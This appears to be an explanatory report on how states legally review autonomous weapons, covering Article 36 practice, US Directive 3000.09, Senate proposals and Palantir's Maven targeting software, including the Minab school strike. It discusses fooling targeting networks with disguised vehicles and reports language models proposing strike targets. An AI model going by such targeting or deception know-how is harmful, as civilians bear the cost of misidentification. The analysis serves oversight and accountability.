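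Few states are known to carry out reviews. SIPRI wrote in 2015 that the vast majority had no procedure, and its 2017 survey described the procedures of nine countries. Buchan repeats a 2019 estimate of fewer than 20. The newest count, from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2024), is around 20, though the office warns that the number is hard to establish. Even if all 20 or so were parties to the Protocol, they would make up fewer than one party in eight. Others may review weapons without telling anyone, since Article 36 does not require a permanent committee and a single qualified official can do the review.

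### The reviewer's questions

The reviewer of the invented loitering munition from the first section starts by checking whether a treaty bans or restricts it. Treaties cover chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and landmines, among others. The munition is none of these, and no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons.

The reviewer then asks whether the munition would cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries out of proportion to its military purpose. Lawand and colleagues list the medical data needed to judge this, such as the expected size of wounds, the likely death rate and whether field hospitals could treat the injured. An ordinary explosive warhead raises few new questions here.

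Deciding whether the munition is indiscriminate by nature is harder. A weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The lawyer needs the engineers' figures for the targeting mechanism's accuracy and failure rate, and for the area the weapon affects. The guide recommends that reviewers have the power to order further tests if those figures are not enough.

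The last question is whether troops can use the munition lawfully where they expect to use it. Reviewers consider normal or expected use, and do not have to rule out every possible misuse. If the munition is lawful only in some settings, reviewers can ask the maker to change it, or they can approve it with conditions, which then go into the troops' rules of engagement. Buchan's example is an autonomous incendiary weapon that a reviewer might approve only for use against buildings and vehicles with nobody in or near them.

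Lawyers disagree about whether reviewers should also check weapons directly against the Martens clause. The clause, which appears in several treaties, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no other rule covers. Lawand and colleagues recommend this check in their guide, but Buchan thinks state practice supports using the clause only to interpret other rules. A reviewer who followed the guide could reject an accurate autonomous weapon because it leaves the decision to kill to a machine, while one who followed Buchan would need a more specific rule to reject it.

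### Australian, Dutch and British practice

Australia makes one official, the head of the armed forces' legal service, responsible for weapons reviews. Under the 2005 instruction that Lawand and colleagues describe, other defence agencies must supply ballistics information and assessments of the weapon's effects. Lawyers review major projects as they pass through the approval process. A document that the Department of Defence released under freedom-of-information law requires staff to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point, and to obtain a review before a new or materially modified weapon enters service. The legal service keeps a register with a copy of every review. People can request these records, but the government may withhold anything whose release would harm national security.

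The Netherlands has used a committee to review weapons since 1978. Its permanent members come from the defence ministry, and it can call in experts from elsewhere. A committee is more likely to show the file to an engineer or doctor, which a lawyer working alone might not think to do. The Dutch also look closely at components. In a joint paper with Switzerland that Buchan cites, they said a targeting sensor bought as part of a missile system belongs in the review of that system. By the same reasoning, reviewers should examine the neural network in a munition along with its warhead.

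In Britain, military lawyers review a weapon in stages as it moves from concept to purchase. They review foreign equipment even if the seller's government has already done so, and they review a system again after any change in its use or capability. Britain has published less than Australia about the process. The UK government (2016) warned that national security would always limit openness because reviews deal with classified performance data.

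Legal review procedures for weapons mostly date from a time when people chose the targets. Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force wrote in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) that no state had published its approach to reviewing autonomous weapons until shortly before March 2024.

### When software selects the target

The law of armed conflict includes three rules about targeting. Distinction requires attacking only military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and precautions requires taking feasible steps to reduce that harm. Traditional weapons reviews largely leave commanders to apply these rules. When reviewing a rifle, for example, a reviewer checks whether soldiers can aim it accurately but leaves them to decide whom to shoot.

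A munition that chooses among vehicles takes over part of the targeting decision. Copeland therefore proposes an additional "functional review" of the targeting software. Reviewers identify each function that the targeting rules govern, decide how well the software must perform it, and obtain performance data. They then assess the legal risk in different settings and decide how much human control the weapon needs. Testers run the software through realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactics, which may show that it performs a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. Australia added this step to its guide and planned to trial it over one to two years from March 2024.

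The functional review requires lawyers to read each error rate together with the number of trials it is based on. One false alarm among 50 civilian vehicles is a measured rate of 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 9%.

Buchan also warns that a weapon using a neural network may distinguish well between soldiers and civilians in tests, but if nobody can explain how, its success may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy could disguise a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. He would put the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to restrict the weapon to defence, to stable surroundings or to use under direct human control, or reject it if such limits are impossible or inadequate.

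That is a demanding standard, since engineers often cannot explain a network's individual decisions. Reviewers could reasonably give more weight to broad testing than Buchan suggests, provided they approve the weapon only for the conditions tested. His own example supports this. He imagines an armed robotic vehicle that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they can rely on the vehicle, and does not need to know why the network fails on rough ground to write it.

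Some software needs a legal review even if it never fires a weapon. Buchan argues that Israel's Lavender system, which marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, is a "means of warfare" because it directly affects the army's ability to attack, although people make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain would not qualify. But the United States limits its legal reviews to weapons and weapon systems, so on Buchan's account a program that only proposes targets could fall outside them.

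### The same error rate at sea and in a town

Suppose a hypothetical recogniser flags 90% of the military objects it sees and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. One munition uses it to find enemy boats in a quiet stretch of sea, and another uses it to find armoured vehicles in a town.

| | Sea | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects present | 40 | 10 |
| Civilian objects present | 10 | 2,000 |
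| Correct alarms (90% of military objects) | 36 | 9 |
| False alarms (2% of civilian objects) | 0.2 on average | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are civilian | 0.6% | 82% |

If *C* is the number of civilian objects, *M* the number of military ones, *f* the false-alarm rate and *d* the detection rate, then:

civilian share of alarms = *fC* / (*fC* + *dM*)

The recogniser is equally accurate in both places, but the town has 200 civilian vehicles for every military one, so false alarms greatly outnumber correct ones. At these error rates, half the alarms are false when there are 45 civilian objects for each military one. To keep false alarms below 1% of all alarms, there must be fewer than one civilian object for every two military ones.

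No treaty sets a maximum for the share of a weapon's attacks that hit civilian objects. A reviewer could reasonably approve the munition for the quiet sea, where it would raise a false alarm about once in five searches. In the town, more than four in five of its attacks would hit civilian vehicles, so it would be very hard to argue that it was directed at military targets.

However, approving the munition for "use at sea" would be too broad. If 2,000 fishing boats entered the same stretch of water, they would cause more than half of the alarms. The condition should therefore limit how many civilian objects may be present, and the commander needs a way to check their number before launch.

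A human check helps less than one might expect. Suppose an operator in the town approves every correct alarm and rejects nine in ten false ones. The munition would then attack nine military vehicles and four civilian ones, so almost a third of its attacks would still be wrong.

The recogniser in the town would need a false-alarm rate of one in 40,000 to match the civilian share at sea. To confirm that rate by the rule of three, testers would have to show it about 120,000 civilian vehicles similar to those in the town without a single false alarm.

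### New reviews after retraining

A review's findings apply to the version that the reviewers examined. In their 2006 guide, Lawand and colleagues recommend a new review whenever a state modifies a weapon or learns something new about its performance or effects, including after purchase. At the time, a modification usually meant new hardware or a new use. A maker may now retrain a neural network every week, and a full legal review of every version would be impractical.

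Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. In his view, software that defends a state's own computer networks needs a new review if its makers modify it to pursue attackers into enemy networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. He rejects the idea that Article 36 requires continuous review of AI weapons. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) instead favour ongoing review of weapons that learn.

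Retraining is hard to fit into Buchan's test because nobody can tell in advance whether it will make a material difference. In the earlier munition example, the retrained network found more tanks but misclassified 20% of farm tractors instead of 5%. Suppose both versions label every misclassified tractor as an armoured vehicle, and a valley contains 10 tanks and 100 tractors. The old version would flag 9 tanks and 5 tractors, so 36% of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. The new version would flag between 9 and 10 tanks and 20 tractors, raising the civilian share to about 68%. That is clearly a material change, although the maker might describe the update as a routine improvement.

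Continuous testing with occasional legal review would deal with most of this problem. When legal reviewers approve a weapon, they could set a maximum false-alarm rate for each class of civilian object and list the environments where the weapon may be used. Engineers would test every new version against those limits. If a version exceeded one, or if commanders wanted to use the weapon in an environment not on the list, the reviewers would assess it again. This would satisfy Buchan's test without relying on the maker to judge which changes are material.

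A legal review before launch would not work for a weapon that keeps learning afterwards, because the version that attacks would differ from every version tested. Reviewing the weapon after each mission would come too late for the people it had already attacked. It is safer to freeze the network while the weapon is in the field, then bring its data home and retrain the network there.

Copeland proposes involving lawyers throughout a weapon's life. They would first tell designers what the law requires, then rule on whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in war, and monitor whether it remains lawful in service.

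Other proposals since 2025 also favour checks throughout a system's life. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) draws on surveys, interviews and workshops from a project with 47 lawyers, soldiers, engineers and other experts. Its list of recommended practices includes monitoring systems continuously through legal and technical audits. The list records the experts' recommendations and does not show whether such audits catch unlawful weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a March 2025 meeting in Geneva where government experts compared their review procedures.

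Governments discussed draft rules on autonomous weapons at the UN in March 2026 (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The draft included measures on legal reviews and testing. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, wanted these measures to become binding law (*Box IV*, 2026). It also objected to a reference to testing with "realistic simulations", arguing that simulations could indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons would behave. This goes too far, because simulations can also expose many faults in a learned system, as long as testers check them against live runs.

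### States judging their own weapons

The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the treaty article, objects that no international body checks whether states carry out reviews or do them properly. States do not have to publish their findings, and they have not agreed international standards for reaching them. The group warns that states could interpret the law narrowly and reach inconsistent conclusions, and so introduce unacceptable weapons. The lawyers also often have a conflict of interest, because they work for the ministry that wants the weapon.

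Defenders of secrecy can argue that publishing a review's findings could reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy. Parties to the Protocol must still share their review procedures with one another if asked, and some go further. Sweden's review body includes members from outside the defence ministry, and its decisions can be appealed to the government. Lawand and colleagues reported in 2006 that most American reviews were unclassified and available on request, although *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023) describes the US as disclosing its review process but not its reviews of particular weapons.

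States also have selfish reasons to review weapons honestly. An early review can save them from spending years on a weapon they cannot legally use. According to UNODA's *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024), the Dutch disarmament ambassador said that reviews increase public support for defence purchases and give manufacturers parameters for their designs. Every buyer that is party to the Protocol must make its own assessment, so a widely exported weapon should face several independent reviews.

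These are good reasons to think that some states review weapons carefully, but they do not answer the objection. Most buyers have no known review procedure, so an exported weapon may face few reviews or none after the first. The incentive to avoid wasted spending is strongest at the start of a project and weakens greatly once a ministry has a finished weapon and a war to fight. Outsiders also cannot tell a rigorous secret review from a careless one. A state could reduce this problem without revealing a weapon's weaknesses by publishing how many weapons it reviews each year, how many it rejects or restricts, and what evidence it requires for software that selects targets.

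Even an honest review is limited in scope, because the reviewer applies existing law. Georgia Hinds of the Red Cross told the UN disarmament office's 2024 event that reviews cannot assess whether that law is adequate for new technology. At the same event, Richard Moyes, who directs the group Article 36, said reviews should not replace new rules on autonomous weapons. Governments remain divided on such rules. When the UN expert group adopted its final report in 2026, Türkiye said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, according to a United Nations transcript. A treaty could give reviewers clearer limits to apply, but unless it also provided for inspections, each state would still apply them to its own secret test data.

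## Directive 3000.09 and the senior review of autonomous weapons

In the United States, some weapons that select their own targets need senior approval in addition to testing and legal review. Three senior Pentagon officials must agree before formal development starts, and three must agree again before troops receive the weapon. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023, requires this review. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive, and his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) calls the replacement the first major update.

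The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It is a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It covers only the Pentagon's own organisations and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

### What counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if a person can watch it and stop an attack in time, though the directive calls this type "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

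A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a model of tank. A soldier who circles four tanks on a screen has therefore selected the targets. If the soldier instead sends a munition to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, the munition selects the targets.

Weapons that lock on after launch are harder to classify. They count as semi-autonomous if the troops' procedures "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. Suppose an operator sees a tank column and launches a munition that arrives ten minutes later. At 30 kilometres an hour the column could be five kilometres away by then, and the seeker might find a line of lorries instead. The directive sets no minimum probability, so the classification depends on how much officials trust the procedures.

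The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may include software that only proposes targets.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. For example, a commander who studies a stretch of road, concludes that only enemy vehicles are using it and launches a munition there has exercised judgment, even if the munition picks which vehicle to hit.

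Officials sometimes describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official cited it for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. "In the loop" generally means that a person selects each target, and if that were required, there would be no autonomous weapons for senior officials to review. Before the 2023 update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase never appeared in department policy, and the 2023 directive does not contain it either.

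### What changed in 2023

The new version is 24 pages long, up from 15, but adds no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Compared with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), it tightens some requirements and loosens others.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officials | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman |
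| Defensive systems exempt from senior review | Those on or at crewed platforms and bases | Also networked defences located elsewhere, and those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Permitted targets of those systems | Anything except humans | Equipment and other objects only |
| Loss of the radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start selecting targets | No separate rule |
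| Modified weapons | No stated trigger for a new senior review | New review if the weapon differs "substantially" |
| AI | No specific rules | Must follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles |
| Urgent-need waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |
| Working group | None | Supports the approving officials |

Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its radio link has an autonomous mode, so it would still need senior review unless another exemption applied. But designers now have to infer this from the definitions, whereas the old rule gave them a plain instruction.

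### Two weapons on the flowchart

The 2023 version includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A weapon avoids the review if it meets any of these conditions:

- An earlier approval covers it, or its only intended use is semi-autonomous.
- People supervise it, and it defends bases or platforms with people present against urgent or massed attacks, engaging only objects.
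- People supervise it, and it defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again engaging only objects.
- It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

A new air-defence battery that works like Patriot and guards an air base would not need senior review. Its automatic mode makes it autonomous, and no earlier approval covers it, but it meets the second condition because people supervise it, its intended targets are incoming missiles, and the base has personnel. It would still go through ordinary testing, legal review and acquisition.

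The exemption therefore covers systems like Patriot, which killed three coalition airmen in 2003, because the flowchart depends on intended use and Patriot's crews intended to shoot down missiles. Missile attacks are fast enough to justify letting the battery fire automatically, but their speed is a poor reason to skip a review that would take place long before any attack. A better defence is that armed forces have used such systems for decades and know them well, although the 2003 shootings show that familiar systems can also have serious faults.

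If the invented loitering munition from the first section chooses its own targets within an area, it does need senior review, before development and again before fielding. This is because no earlier approval covers it, "armoured vehicles" is a general class of target, and the munition attacks with a warhead instead of defending anything.

Adding a second mode, in which the soldier picks each vehicle, would not exempt the munition from senior review, because a weapon with both modes counts as autonomous. Removing the area mode would exempt it. Because the hardware could stay the same, the directive also forbids commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover without senior approval. That rule is important for drones such as the Altius, which Just Security cites as an example of a weapon with more technical autonomy than its stated use requires.

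### What the senior officials check

The first review takes place before formal development, which for smaller programmes begins after the preliminary design review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve. They check that the munition's design allows appropriate human judgment and minimises failures. The munition must also keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for input. The officials also check that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", and that test plans and a preliminary legal review exist.

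In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. Test results from realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, should be available by then, and the legal review should be complete. The weapon must have controls that trained operators readily understand, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use. Its developers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

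Only the first review explicitly includes the risk to non-targets, but reliable figures for how often the munition attacks tractors would not exist until the second. The second review covers the risk indirectly, because officials must check that the weapon complies with the law of war and that its testing matches the consequences of an unintended engagement. The second review could easily be changed to include the risk explicitly and require the measured error rates.

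Under the directive, "fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use, whichever acquisition route it came through. A programme on the Pentagon's fast route therefore still needs senior approval if its weapon qualifies, even though such programmes often escape the operational testing office's oversight. A weapon that the Pentagon buys ready-made appears to need only the second review.

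A working group supports the approving officials. Its members represent the policy, acquisition and research offices, the Pentagon's lawyers, its AI office, the operational testers and the Joint Staff, and all must be government employees or serving troops. The group also advises on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if a service or agency asks. A service that is sure its weapon is exempt can record its reasons without asking the group. This saves time on obvious cases, but it means the organisation that wants the weapon makes the first decision about whether it needs senior review.

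Both reviews also require consistency with the Pentagon's AI ethical principles and its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The gaps that GAO found in AI projects suggest that officials should ask for evidence of this consistency, not just a general assurance. Those projects included work on target recognition (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026), but nobody has said publicly whether any needed senior review. A bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, defines the responsible AI plan as the version in effect on 1 January 2025, so later changes to the plan would not affect the bill's definition.

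### Testing after a change

Under the 2012 version, testers had to run a regression test after software changes to confirm that critical safety features still worked. The 2023 version instead calls for the "best-available" methods, with automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. It applies to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review.

Both versions require extra tests when a change creates a new "operating state". For the munition, the states might be searching, tracking and diving. A state transition matrix is a table that shows how the weapon can move between states. If engineers add a state in which the munition returns to its launcher, the table gets a new entry and testers know what to examine. Changes to the table may require new operational tests of the whole system.

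This works well for software with written rules. But retraining a neural network can change which vehicles cause the munition to dive while leaving the three states and the links between them unchanged. The Congressional Research Service interprets the directive as requiring new tests when machine learning changes the operating state. The definition of "operating state", "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", is broad enough to support this reading, but a programme manager could argue that the retrained munition has no new state. The manager would still have to do "appropriate" testing, which the directive requires after any change.

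The director of operational testing makes many of the practical decisions about testing, including which data to collect after the initial operational tests and how thoroughly to test a new state. The 2025 cuts to the director's office left fewer people to make them.

### Waivers and secrecy

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the approving officials may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops this exception, but a separate paragraph and other Pentagon directives still require a legal review, so a waiver probably cannot remove that requirement. Human Rights Watch nevertheless urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent.

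The Pentagon has disclosed very little about its senior reviews of autonomous weapons. Nine months after the directive was updated, a DefenseScoop headline read *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A month later, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described a drone programme that could force the Pentagon to make decisions about such weapons sooner. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the senior review has ever stopped or changed a weapon.

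Congress now receives more information than the public. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace three duties that it added through successive annual defence acts:

- The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to explain any change to the directive to the defence committees within 30 days.
- The act for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
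- The act for 2026 requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. A six-month waiver could therefore continue for three years without a new explanation. They suggest requiring notice of extensions and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

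### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, in NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As far as public reporting shows, no new version had appeared by 5 December 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest available. The Pentagon could have issued an update without publishing it, but the defence authorisation act for 2024 would require it to tell the congressional defence committees.

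The White House argues in the memorandum that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and keep them controllable. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the yearly reviews as a way to keep up with the technology. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, similarly told NOTUS that new inventions could make a policy outdated in six months.

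A yearly review is a sensible response to that problem. It is harder to show that the senior review is one of the unnecessary barriers. The directive already exempts most automatic defences and allows a waiver in emergencies, and the Pentagon has published no example of a useful weapon that the review delayed. A long approval process could still discourage developers from proposing autonomous weapons, and records of reviews would not show that effect.

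Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the deadline within a week. In a letter to Defence Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces.

His six questions asked:

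- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including through targets that AI software recommends
- whether the Pentagon had assessed enemy plans to use such incidents against American access to bases
- how it was balancing speed against the risk of enemy manipulation
- what would protect civilians in host countries
- whether allies received briefings about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory
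- which staff were responsible for reducing civilian harm from these systems.

Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and had heard nothing when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he wrote. The third question deserves the most attention in a revision, because ordinary tests measure how often a weapon fails by accident, whereas an enemy looks for the one disguise that works and then uses it repeatedly.

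Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who led the 2023 update, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons and that the current text could adapt to new technology. But he saw an opportunity for Congress to codify the human role in decisions about force.

Demand for senior reviews may soon rise. On 30 November 2026, the officials setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command scheduled its first operations for no later than October 2027, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command's mission includes rapidly building large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. Each new type that chooses its own targets would need two rounds of approval unless an exemption applied.

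### The Senate bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds technical requirements. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. The system would also have to supply enough monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its target selection.

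The draft would write the existing senior review into law and set testing criteria. The operational testing office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. A new repository would hold records of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The missing data from the 2003 F/A-18 shooting and the Navy's silence about its 2025 drone boat accidents show why the records and the repository would be useful. The repository would help only if programme offices reported to it honestly, and they could easily leave out near misses because nobody was hurt.

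The committee is open to autonomous weapons. Its text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, apparently the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would make it department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable". The Republican majority agreed to include the text in the draft.

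The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the department a year from enactment to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. They note that the Senate draft does not mention the directive's waiver. This could cause trouble in an emergency, because the deputy secretary can waive department policy but may not be able to waive a law. Congress could avoid the problem by writing a time-limited waiver into the law. Basumallik and colleagues also suggest letting the law expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit it.

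In mid-2026 both texts were still committee drafts, and Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would reach final passage. The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. In the Pentagon memo of 30 November, officials were still planning for the possibility that Congress would pass no law for the new command, which suggests that at least this part of the bill was still unsettled at the start of December.

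### Measuring "substantial" and "appropriate"

Critics often say that the directive does not explain how to measure its most important terms. For example, a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it differs "substantially" from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The difference must also be large enough to take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

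The retrained munition that misclassifies 20% of tractors instead of 5% is a difficult case. Its maker could argue that the earlier approval still applies because the network's design, the mission and the target list are unchanged. A reviewer could reply that a fourfold rise in errors over farmland is substantial. Either reading is consistent with the directive unless the original approval set a limit on such errors.

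Error limits like those suggested earlier for legal reviews would help here too. If the senior officials had approved the munition on condition that it misclassified no more than 6% of tractors, the new version would fall outside that approval, however "substantially" was interpreted.

Such limits would also help with gradual change. Suppose each of ten updates raises the tractor error rate by a tenth of its previous value. Each increase looks minor, but together they raise the rate from 5% to 13%. Under the directive, officials compare a new version with the approved weapon, not with the previous update, so they should notice the increase if they apply the directive correctly and somebody has kept the original figures. However, the directive explicitly requires services to document a decision only when they find that a weapon falls under one of the exemptions, not when they decide that an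 earlier approval still covers a modified weapon.

"Appropriate" is harder to replace with a number. The US government's argument for flexibility is convincing, because a rule that a person must approve every shot would disable a ship's defences against a missile attack. But flexibility does not rule out numbers, since different weapons can have different measures. For the munition, one measure could be how much the scene changes after the commander last sees it. If 20 civilian vehicles a minute enter the search area, a munition that searches for 30 minutes encounters 600 vehicles the commander never saw. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would wrongly flag 12 of them. A three-minute limit would reduce this to about one.

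The Senate draft makes the human role more concrete, but it has the same gap. NOTUS observed that it does not detail what human judgment would look like. A munition with a stop button would seem to meet the requirement for intervention even if its dive lasts four seconds and an operator needs six to recognise a mistake and press the button. Testers could measure both times, and the law could require the operator's response to be shorter than the dive.

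The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. It contains no thresholds, sets no deadline for them and does not require anyone to publish them. It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission, but does not quantify those levels. The revision could require the approving officials to set limits for each weapon in the first review and check the test results against them in the second.

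## Targeting and command software: Maven and Agent Network

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target. Much of the AI that US forces used in 2026 was software that helps people select targets. The Pentagon's main system of this kind is Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources into one picture, which staff use to find targets and plan strikes. People still decide what to attack, so Maven is decision-support software.

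US forces have used Maven for targeting since at least 2019, when it supported the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In March 2026 Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg designated it a programme of record, making it an established Pentagon acquisition programme. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes it as effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services.

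In the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could process before Maven. Maven used commercial language models. Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn court filing that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used in strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

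Much less public evidence exists about how accurate the software is. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its score fell to 30% in snow. Those figures cannot be applied to the current version. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when US forces introduced early military AI in Somalia, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The rise alone does not show that AI caused the harm, because the number and kind of strikes can change at the same time.

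### Why weapons review can miss it

A cruise missile goes through legal review and years of testing before a navy fires it. It has worked as specified if it explodes within a few metres of the coordinates it receives. The software that helped produce those coordinates is not a weapon under the usual reading of US rules, so it can go into use without legal review or senior review.

Maven is still subject to the Pentagon's rules on software development and operational testing of AI, which cover more than weapons. Its formal programme status should make those rules harder to avoid. But nobody has to answer the questions a weapons reviewer would ask, such as how many civilian buildings the system wrongly proposes as targets and in which surroundings its error rate becomes unacceptable.

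### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10.45 on the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Later counts range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a blog post relaying a Bloomberg investigation. US officials told The New York Times that an inquiry had found the United States responsible. As of 20 September, the US government had not said so publicly.

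The best-supported cause of the school strike is an out-of-date record. US intelligence had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report relaying US coverage. Foreign Policy In Focus notes that the school also had a public website with photographs of its pupils. Reporting cited by Just Security in July indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike.

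In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the strike to human error, citing sources. In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. Both accounts can be true, because relying too much on software is a human error. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

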